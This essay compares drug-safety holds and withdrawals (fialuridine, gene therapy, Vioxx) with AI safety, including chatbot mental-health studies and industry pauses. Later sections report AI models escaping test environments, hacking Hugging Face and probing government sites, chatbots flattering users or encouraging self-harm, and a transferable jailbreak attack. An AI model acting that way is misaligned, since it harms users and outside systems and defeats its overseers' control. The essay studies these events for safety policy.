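For eight weeks the trial seemed to be going very well, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). The amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply, and their side effects were fairly mild. After the ninth week they had more nausea, vomiting and cramps. The researchers lowered the dose for four patients and eventually took three off the drug. One of those three went into the hospital with a failing liver on June 25, about 13 weeks into the trial and 17 days after the last dose.

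The researchers stopped the trial the next day and saw all 15 patients within a few days. Six more patients still developed severe poisoning over the following weeks. Five of the seven poisoned patients died, and the other two probably survived only because of liver transplants. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the trial, counted eight patients with serious liver or pancreas damage in its *Response to the FDA Task Force Report on Fialuridine* (1993).

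All seven severe cases were among the ten patients who had taken fialuridine for more than two months. Four patients had joined two months after the others, and none became severely ill. Their late start probably protected them, much as sentinel dosing would have protected most of the men in London.

The researchers mistook early signs of harm for recovery. Doctors check for liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak from dying liver cells into the blood. The same enzymes rise for a while when the immune system clears hepatitis B, because it destroys infected cells. Doctors had seen these temporary rises, called flares, in patients who responded well to interferon, the approved treatment. In earlier fialuridine trials, researchers had taken rising enzymes as a sign that the drug was working. In the final trial, the patients' enzyme levels barely changed even though their livers were failing.

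The causes of earlier deaths were also unclear. Three patients in a previous trial died within six months of taking the drug, but they also had HIV and were taking other medicines. In the next trial, a 59-year-old man died four months after finishing a 28-day course, but he had had gallbladder surgery in between, which made the cause harder to determine. The Institute of Medicine's committee later identified his death as the first clearly caused by fialuridine. The researchers had suspected the drug and told patients in the final trial about this. Their suspicion helps explain why they stopped within a day when a second patient showed the same pattern.

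The best evidence for an earlier stop came from a study of 16 healthy volunteers in the spring of 1993, two of whom had sharp rises in liver enzymes. Neither had hepatitis B, so the rises could not be flares of that disease, and critics argued that Eli Lilly, which owned the drug, should have halted every trial. The committee disagreed because the volunteers had no symptoms and had taken only 10 mg, while patients had apparently tolerated totals of 100 to more than 1,000 mg. But the patients' trials were too short to show whether the drug caused harm slowly, which weakens the committee's defense.

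A more sensitive blood test also came late, in June. Older measurements had suggested that half of the drug left the blood within one to four hours, but the new test showed that it took 28 to 30 hours, which meant that the drug could build up in the body. Fialuridine gets into the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* calls it the clearest example of a drug destroying the liver in this way. The same paper says the poisoning varies greatly between species, which limited what animal tests could reveal.

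Official reviewers disagreed about blame. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident," while the FDA warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting rules and departed from the study plan, according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The Institute of Medicine found no negligence. Its committee also tested one of the FDA's proposed remedies, comparing the number of deaths in a trial with the number expected from the disease. This comparison would have given a convincing warning only in the last trial, where every death came after the researchers had stopped the trial.

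The committee recommended independent safety monitors, comparison groups and at least six months of follow-up for drugs suspected of altering DNA. It also wanted sponsors to consider whether they knew enough to enroll a large group at once. But it doubted that these measures would have changed the outcome much, and it warned that most side effects go unnoticed in a short trial of 20 to 40 patients.

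### Diethylstilbestrol and the next generation

Much of the harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) appeared in the children of the women who took it. Doctors prescribed this synthetic estrogen to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. The women had a higher risk of breast cancer, according to *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and Cancer*, an archived fact sheet. Their daughters had higher risks of breast cancer, fertility problems and a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix called clear cell adenocarcinoma. Their sons had other health problems. Studies of the grandchildren were only beginning some 40 years after the prescriptions ended.

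*DES and Cancer*, by DES Action, a group that represents exposed families, puts a daughter's risk of the rare cancer at about 1 in 1,000. A trial that gave DES to 3,000 pregnant women would have led to one or two cases among roughly 1,500 daughters. Researchers would have had to follow the daughters into adulthood to find those cases, and a trial that ended at birth would have missed them no matter how many women it enrolled.

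### Fast and slow harms from chatbots

Users found Tay's insults and Galactica's invented references within hours. Emotional reliance on a chatbot develops over weeks, and each message may look harmless or even kind. Any damage would appear in the user's sleep, work and relationships with other people.

Loneliness, delusions and suicidal thoughts are also common among people who never use a chatbot, so researchers can't tell what the chatbot caused by counting distressed users. They need a comparison group, as they did for the liver problems in the painkiller study.

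### What trials of chatbot use have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different topics. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but there was no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT was the reason.

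Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized the chatbot's manner instead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

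At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was four points. Users of the warm versions had no better emotional or social health, but they were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This estimate is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. A company that tests a new personality for a few days will measure its appeal near the peak. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, it counted users returning the next day in the model's favor.

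Flattering chatbots made people slightly less satisfied with their contact with friends and family. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled styles of chatbot, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

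In the most direct test, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.1 standard deviations, a small change, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being did not change.

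The result is surprising because participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. The reduction was larger among people who had held accounts for longer, but minutes of daily use made no difference. If the effect grows the longer people have used ChatGPT, trials of new users will underestimate it. The evidence is weakened because participants knew which group they were in, and because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

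Only one of these research groups followed users for about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and later reached 439 of them again. People who stayed heavily involved reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The statistical links were weak, and the study was not an experiment, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to the characters.

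Other trials found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness for up to a week, and a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot felt better than those without one. These findings are compatible with the others, because a chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and still, over a year, take up time they would have spent with friends. Together, the trials give fairly good evidence of small average effects on social life, and much weaker evidence of lasting damage.

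### Rare and severe cases

The trials provide very little evidence about psychosis or suicide. Even if none of the 981 people in the MIT trial had become delusional, the risk could still have been as high as 1 in 327, by the rule of three. At that rate, more than two million of 800 million users would become delusional.

OpenAI has the data to look for rarer events. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that each week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% talked explicitly about possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) applied the suicide figure to more than 800 million weekly users and got over a million people. By the same arithmetic, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis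 or mania.

OpenAI published no comparable figure for people who don't use chatbots, and it warned that its estimates could change significantly. It said an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65 to 80%. This figure measures the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether users fared better.

Medical records provide evidence from outside the company. Researchers in Denmark searched the files of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT," including misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, in 11 cases. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called these cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only those that staff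 had written down. The researchers said they had not shown that chatbots caused the patients' decline. They also said some patients used chatbots in helpful ways.

It is hard to establish the cause of harm in individual cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. A chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But drug use had brought on the episode, so no one can say how the episode would have developed without the chatbot.

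*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and conversations tended to last more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Users wrote 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. The researchers chose these people because something had gone wrong, so the logs are useful for describing bad cases but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

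Those transcripts also made a faster test possible. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives newer models 677 conversation histories drawn from 18 such users and checks how they continue. The models still showed the behavior associated with delusional spirals. A company can run a test like this before release, without waiting months for harm to appear in users, though it measures only the model's replies.

### Who is looking for harm

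Drug trials keep a list of their participants, so the NIH researchers could call in all 15 patients within days, and doctors in two other cities stopped giving fialuridine to five more. One of those five developed numbness and leg pain three or four months after the last dose, and the doctors could still connect it with the drug. Investigators must also report serious reactions, whether or not the patient complains. But this system covers few people and depends on doctors' judgment. A doctor who blames the disease for a patient's symptoms may report them without raising an alarm.

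An AI company's usage logs cover hundreds of millions of people and are available immediately, so the company could spot a change in conversations that affects only 1 user in 10,000. But the logs don't show whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into the hospital.

Automated searches of these logs also produce many false alarms. Suppose 700 of every million users show real signs of psychosis. A hypothetical detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 healthy users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Clinicians can review the flagged conversations, but the experts who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

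User complaints are a good way to detect faults that annoy people, but a poor way to detect flattery, which many users prefer. They are even worse for detecting delusions, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great discovery has no reason to complain. Relatives may notice first, but they usually can't see the conversations.

Incident databases collect cases from news reports and other public sources. They can reveal a new type of harm, but they don't count unharmed users, and publicity affects which cases are included. They can also repeat mistakes. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, covers the Danish records study in its incident monitor entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to the entry's AI-written summary, the study found that chatbots can worsen symptoms. The entry also classifies the harm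 as one that chatbot use "directly led to." The Danish researchers had said they could not show that chatbots caused the harm.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody was clearly hurt. That would bring AI closer to drug safety reporting and might expose a pattern sooner, but it would not supply the comparison group. To create one, a company could keep a random sample of consenting users on an older version for several months and ask both groups how they were doing. OpenAI already divides its users this way for A/B tests, so it would mainly need to run the test for longer and ask about users' lives as well as their opinion of the chatbot.

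## Halting a whole class of treatments or models

After one trial harms participants, a regulator may stop other trials in which nobody has been hurt. This is reasonable if the treatments share the mechanism that caused the harm. If two drugs contain the same toxic impurity, an injury from one is evidence about the other, even if they treat different diseases. The injury is very weak evidence about a third drug that treats the same disease as the first but lacks the impurity.

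Regulators usually have to decide which trials to stop before anyone is sure of the mechanism of harm. The FDA has faced this problem repeatedly with gene therapy. Developers deliver genes into cells with a few kinds of modified virus, called vectors, and often use the same vector for several diseases.

### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder that keeps the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. He controlled it with medicine and a low-protein diet. On September 13, 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified cold virus, an adenovirus, into the artery that supplied his liver. The virus carried a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

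The FDA stopped Gelsinger's trial and suspended two others, in which the drug company Schering-Plough was treating liver tumors. Those patients had a different disease and received a different gene, but they were getting the same kind of virus by a similar route. If the virus had killed Gelsinger, as his immune reaction suggested, they might be in danger too.

FDA inspectors then found that the Pennsylvania team had given Gelsinger the infusion when his ammonia level was above the protocol's limit, and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants. In January 2000 the agency halted all the gene therapy trials at the team's institute. This second class was defined by shared management rather than by a virus, because poor supervision could endanger participants whatever vector they received.

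To judge a whole class of treatments, regulators also need to hear about injuries in other trials. When the National Institutes of Health asked researchers for their records on adenovirus trials, it received reports of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of them on time.

### The leukemias in Paris

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID) lack a working copy of a gene that immune cells need in order to develop. Without treatment, infections usually kill them within a year or two. In 1999 Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and their colleagues in Paris began removing blood stem cells from such boys, adding a working copy of the gene with a mouse retrovirus and returning the cells to the body. Nine of the first ten boys developed working immune systems.

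A retrovirus inserts its genes into a cell's DNA, so every descendant of the cell inherits them. The researchers could not control where the virus inserted its genes, and it carried a strong genetic switch that could turn on neighboring genes. In 2002, about two and a half years after treatment, one boy developed an illness like leukemia. In his abnormal cells, the virus had inserted itself near *LMO2*, a gene that can cause childhood leukemia when active in the wrong cells.

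The FDA responded by halting three similar US trials. A single case could have had other causes, and this boy's family had a history of childhood cancer. At the end of the year, a second boy fell ill in the same way. *LMO2-Associated Clonal T Cell Proliferation in Two Patients after Gene Therapy for SCID-X1* (Hacein-Bey-Abina, von Kalle and colleagues, 2003) showed that the virus had switched on *LMO2* in him too. Finding the virus beside the same cancer gene in both boys would have been very unlikely if its position had been irrelevant to their illness.

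On January 14, 2003, the FDA halted about 27 trials, although it knew of no leukemia in any of them. It defined the class as trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. The suspected mechanism was that the vector could turn on a cancer gene in a stem cell, which keeps dividing for years, so one badly placed insertion could give rise to billions of cells. Trials could continue if they used adenovirus, which mostly stays outside the cell's DNA, or put retroviruses into mature cells.

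Halting a narrower class of trials was also defensible. The gene that the French team added helps immune cells multiply, so it might have worked together with *LMO2* in a way that other genes would not. The two boys were also the youngest in the trial, so their age might have raised their risk. If either explanation was right, most of the 27 trials were safer than the French one, but nobody could show this in January 2003.

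### How the FDA eased the 2003 halt

The FDA's outside advisers met at the end of February, and in April the agency began to let trials for life-threatening diseases resume, case by case, considering what other treatment the patients could have. For X-SCID, the advisers wanted to reserve gene therapy for children who had no good prospect of a bone marrow transplant.

This makes sense given the risks. Two of the first ten boys had developed leukemia, which doctors can often treat. A child with a matching sibling had a better than 90% chance of surviving a transplant, so he lost little by waiting for a safer vector. A child with no suitable donor faced near-certain death, so even a one-in-five risk of leukemia was worth taking.

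Later results partly supported defining the class broadly. By 2008, five of the 20 boys in the Paris trial and a similar one in London had developed leukemia, and one had died. Braun, Boztug and colleagues reported in 2014 that retroviral gene therapy had also caused leukemia in seven of their ten patients with a different immune disease, Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome. This was strong evidence that the danger was not peculiar to X-SCID. But in a third immune disease, ADA deficiency, researchers had reported only one leukemia among dozens of treated children by late 2020. The therapy carried a risk of leukemia in all three diseases, but the risk varied so much between them that the French figures would have been a poor guide to any other trial.

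### Elevidys and the limb-girdle trials, 2025–2026

Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a single-infusion treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that wastes the muscles. Its vector, a virus called AAVrh74, delivers a gene for a shortened form of the protein that patients lack. Sarepta was using the same vector in trials of treatments for several kinds of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a group of diseases that mainly weaken the hips and shoulders.

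By July 2025, two boys who had received Elevidys and a participant in a limb-girdle trial had died of acute liver failure. On July 18 the FDA put the limb-girdle trials on hold and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta had already stopped supplying it for patients who could not walk, but refused to stop the remaining shipments because its data showed no new danger to those who could walk, according to Global Genes. It agreed to the FDA's request a few days later.

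Sarepta said that Elevidys and SRP-9004, the therapy in the fatal limb-girdle trial, were distinct products with different doses and manufacturing processes. But the FDA was concerned about the vector they shared, because immune reactions to vectors are probably a major cause of liver damage after gene therapy (Muscular Dystrophy News, *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request*).

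Sarepta had recently benefited from the opposite argument, that its products were related. In June the FDA had granted its vector a platform technology designation, which can let a company reuse evidence from one product when it applies for approval of another. The agency revoked the designation on the day of the hold. A company that seeks this benefit can't easily object when regulators also treat its products as related after a death.

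The hold prevented little or no dosing. It covered four limb-girdle therapies, according to TipRanks' summary of a company filing. Sarepta had paused three of them two days earlier to save money, and it had finished dosing patients in the phase 3 trial of the fourth, SRP-9003, in December 2024. The hold therefore mainly affected patients waiting for SRP-9003 to be approved. In October the therapy met the trial's main goal, making muscles produce the missing protein, according to CGTLive's *Sarepta Therapeutics’ Limb-Girdle Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy SRP-9003 Produces “Robust Expression”* (2025). The hold remained in force afterward, and Sarepta would not tell a reporter how it planned to get it lifted, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Not Done With Gene Therapy Yet*.

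The FDA soon narrowed the Elevidys halt to patients who could not walk. Shipments for other patients resumed at the end of July, after US and Brazilian authorities concluded that the therapy had not caused the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil (AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025)). All three people who died of liver failure had been unable to walk. Such patients tend to be older and heavier, and the dose rises with body weight, so they may receive much more virus.

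In November the agency limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most prominent kind of warning. It also ordered a study of 200 patients, each followed for at least a year, according to an FDA (2025) safety notice. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) cited the restriction as the main reason for a fall in revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Sarepta is now testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the livers of patients who can't walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patient group, reported in March that the trial was enrolling about 25 patients, and the company expects 12-week results in early 2027. The trial also tests the theory that the immune system causes the liver damage, but only weakly, because even if none of the 25 has liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 11%.

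The FDA defined the class by the suspected cause of harm, so it did not stop every gene therapy for Duchenne. Solid Biosciences, which uses a different vector to deliver a similar gene to the same kind of patients, was still hoping for accelerated approval in March 2026, according to BioCentury (2026).

### What AI models can share

An equivalent class of AI models would be those that share whatever caused the harm, but most proposals define the class by something easier to measure.

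Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest criterion to apply because a company knows it in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But compute is a poor guide to many faults. The flattering GPT-4o update must have used nearly the same amount of compute as the version it replaced, and the likely cause of the flattery was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Another company that had trained a much smaller model on such ratings would have had more reason to worry about the same fault than the maker of a huge model trained in some other way.

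Architecture, the basic design of a model, is an even worse basis for deciding which models to halt. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and so are many harmless translation tools. Stopping them all because one caused harm would be like halting every injected drug because of one.

Measured capability comes closer to the mechanism of harm, because a model needs some hacking ability to do much harm by hacking. OpenAI uses this kind of boundary when it calls a model "critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. But capability is only part of the mechanism, since a model also has to attempt the attack, on its own or at a user's direction, and have a connection to the target.

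Some models share a safeguard, or at least a way of training one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made them obey harmful requests. They then tried the strings on other companies' hosted models. The attack succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to assume either that all chatbots shared the weakness or that it was confined to one company's models.

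The experiment also shows an advantage that AI regulators would have over the FDA. They could try the same attack on every leading model in a day or so, without hurting anyone, and restrict only those that failed. The FDA could not give the French vector to children with other diseases to see who developed leukemia. Testing every model this way works for a known attack, but it is less useful for a fault that develops over months of conversation or appears only when the situation does not look like a test.

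The best way to define a class of AI models to halt would probably be to combine features, as the FDA did in 2003. After a break-in, a reasonable class would be models that can hack, run code and reach the internet. Another would be models that share the same weights, because a fault trained into a base model can persist in every product built on it.

### Calls for a common pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company within months. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed the moratorium the letter requested as a fallback.

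The letter covered models more powerful than GPT-4, but it gave no way to measure power, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4. The signatories were worried about what future systems might do and were not responding to a particular injury, whereas the FDA was responding to illness in two children and had identified a likely cause. The length of the proposed pause, six months, was also not tied to any test that a model might pass.

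*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a scheme that looks more like a class hold. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the danger, add precautions, and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

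The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but warned that competitors who agree to stop work together might break antitrust law. The legal version would largely avoid that problem, and it is the only one that resembles what the FDA did in 2003.

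### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The models had been working on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI found out a week after the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's first response came close to the shared-mechanism standard. In its research clusters, it stopped its most advanced models from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The halted class was based on the route the agents had used to get out, and it included models that had done nothing wrong.

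OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some of this training was for Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack. On August 7 OpenAI found a separate reason for caution when it concluded that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
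|---|---|---|
| Runs of advanced models with code or internet tools | Immediately after the July incident | In stages, after individual checks |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | After the July incident | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Summer 2026 | Still on hold on September 1 |
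| Training of the latest models | September 25 | By October 23 |

OpenAI's new safeguards depended on a model's capabilities. It required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a clinical hold, this pause does not require proof of a problem.

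OpenAI later tested whether Astra shared the fault, using the hardest tasks from the original hacking test with tempting targets placed nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The more capable model was safer by that measure, which is a serious problem for any class based on capability alone. But the UK AI Security Institute's simulations gave evidence of the opposite, so one reassuring test was not enough to take Astra out of the class.

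The August controls did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, which led to the second pause, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced that pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). By the time it resumed about four weeks later, it had barred internet access during training. The August controls had evidently been too narrow, like the FDA's decision to stop only three trials after the first leukemia case.

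Outsiders could not check any of this. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Liu (2026) reported that some internet users wanted to know what evidence would let them verify the repairs, while others suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The suspicion is hard to refute, but publicity seems a weak reason to delay Astra's release by some weeks when investors were pressing OpenAI to grow faster.

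### Whether the others should stop too

OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI, though Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests after the company mistakenly connected them to the internet. Meta had reported similar behavior. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the July attack would have led every participating company to stop related work and check its own test environments. Instead, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

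In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). This is a reasonable objection to pausing alone, but it also supports a class hold. The developers that the FDA stopped in January 2003 did not lose ground to US rivals with the same kind of vector, because those rivals had to stop too. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went further, saying that a temporary pause by one company was not enough and that governments should stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

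The main objection to class holds is that they also stop products that do not have the flaw. The Paris leukemias delayed trials of treatments that might have carried much less risk, and a dying patient can't recover the lost months. AI pauses have similar drawbacks. OpenAI's pause stopped some of its safety research, which could not resume until the company moved it to the new secure systems. The monitoring OpenAI introduced uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

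A class hold is justified when the chance that the flaw is shared, multiplied by the harm the hold would prevent, exceeds the benefit people lose by waiting. The first two quantities are very uncertain on the day of the accident, which favors a broad hold if the possible harm is severe. They become clearer within weeks, which favors lifting the hold one product at a time as evidence comes in. The FDA did this in 2003, and OpenAI did something similar with its research in August. The FDA was slower to separate the products for the limb-girdle therapies than for Elevidys, where patients and doctors were already asking for the next shipment.

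Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, defended the August pause on similar grounds, arguing that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. A fixed six months would have been far too long to check one misconfigured network and much too short to find the Paris leukemias, the first of which took two and a half years to appear.

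## Removing a product already in wide use

Unlike trial investigators, Merck had no list of patients to contact when it withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) on September 30, 2004. About two million people were taking the drug, and by Merck's count more than 84 million had used it, according to Connecticut Public (2004).

### Rofecoxib, 1999–2004

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 for arthritis and menstrual pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen block both an enzyme that causes inflammation and a related one that helps protect the stomach. Rofecoxib blocked mainly the inflammation enzyme, so it caused fewer ulcers.

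David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told a Senate committee that before the FDA approved rofecoxib, a Merck study had found nearly seven times the usual heart attack risk (Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). That study was small and lasted only six weeks. In November 2000 Merck published VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients, in which people on high-dose rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen.

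VIGOR had no placebo group, so the fivefold difference in heart attacks between patients on rofecoxib and those on naproxen could have meant that rofecoxib was causing them or that naproxen was preventing them. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen. To explain it alone, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, an extraordinary effect for a common painkiller. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham and his colleagues found no protection from naproxen in the records of a large California health plan.

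In 2002 the FDA added heart attack risk to the drug's label, but outside the "Warnings" section. Graham said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He also said that six weeks before the withdrawal, FDA managers still saw no outstanding safety problem. Graham was a critic of the FDA, his own agency, and these claims are his side of a bitter internal dispute.

The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It compared 25 mg a day with placebo in 2,586 people. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug and 26 on placebo (*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*). The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year, a difference of one extra event a year for about every 140 people treated.

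The safety board recommended stopping the trial, according to the FDA. Merck told the agency about the recommendation on September 27, according to a copy of the FDA's advisory on the health information site NATAP. Three days later, the company announced the worldwide withdrawal.

The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk had not changed much over time and that the data were compatible with an increase early in treatment. The extra risk had at first seemed to begin only after 18 months, which would have reassured anyone who had taken the drug briefly, but the trial had too few early events to show this reliably.

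### Estimating the harm

Some rofecoxib users would have had heart attacks anyway, so researchers have to estimate the excess:

extra cases = years of use × ordinary yearly risk × (risk ratio − 1)

Graham estimated that there were 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States. He used the risk ratios from Merck's two trials, about 5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard dose. US pharmacies had filled about 107 million prescriptions, 18% of them for the high dose, and the ordinary risk was 8 to 12 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year. These figures give roughly his range if the average prescription lasted 25 days.

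The result depends heavily on the risk ratio. Reducing the ratio from 2 to 1.5 halves the number of extra cases, and Graham's earlier estimate, which used lower ratios from the California records, was only about 28,000. He thought 30 to 40% of the people in his higher range had died. The placebo trial had too few deaths to support or refute this, though deaths were similar in its two groups.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. The figure comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the placebo trial. It is probably far too high, because the trial's patients were supposed to take the drug every day for three years, and many ordinary users took it for much less time.

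Merck could have acted sooner. By the end of 2000, its trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions had recorded 52 heart attacks among about 20,700 people, and the risk was roughly twice as high on rofecoxib. Medical records might also have revealed the danger. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared British patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use months earlier, and found a detectable signal within two years of launch. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a study of European records, found a strong association as early as the third quarter of 2000. But both groups knew which drug and which injury to look for. A system that screened every drug for every injury would also have raised many false alarms.

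### How often drugs are withdrawn, and how quickly

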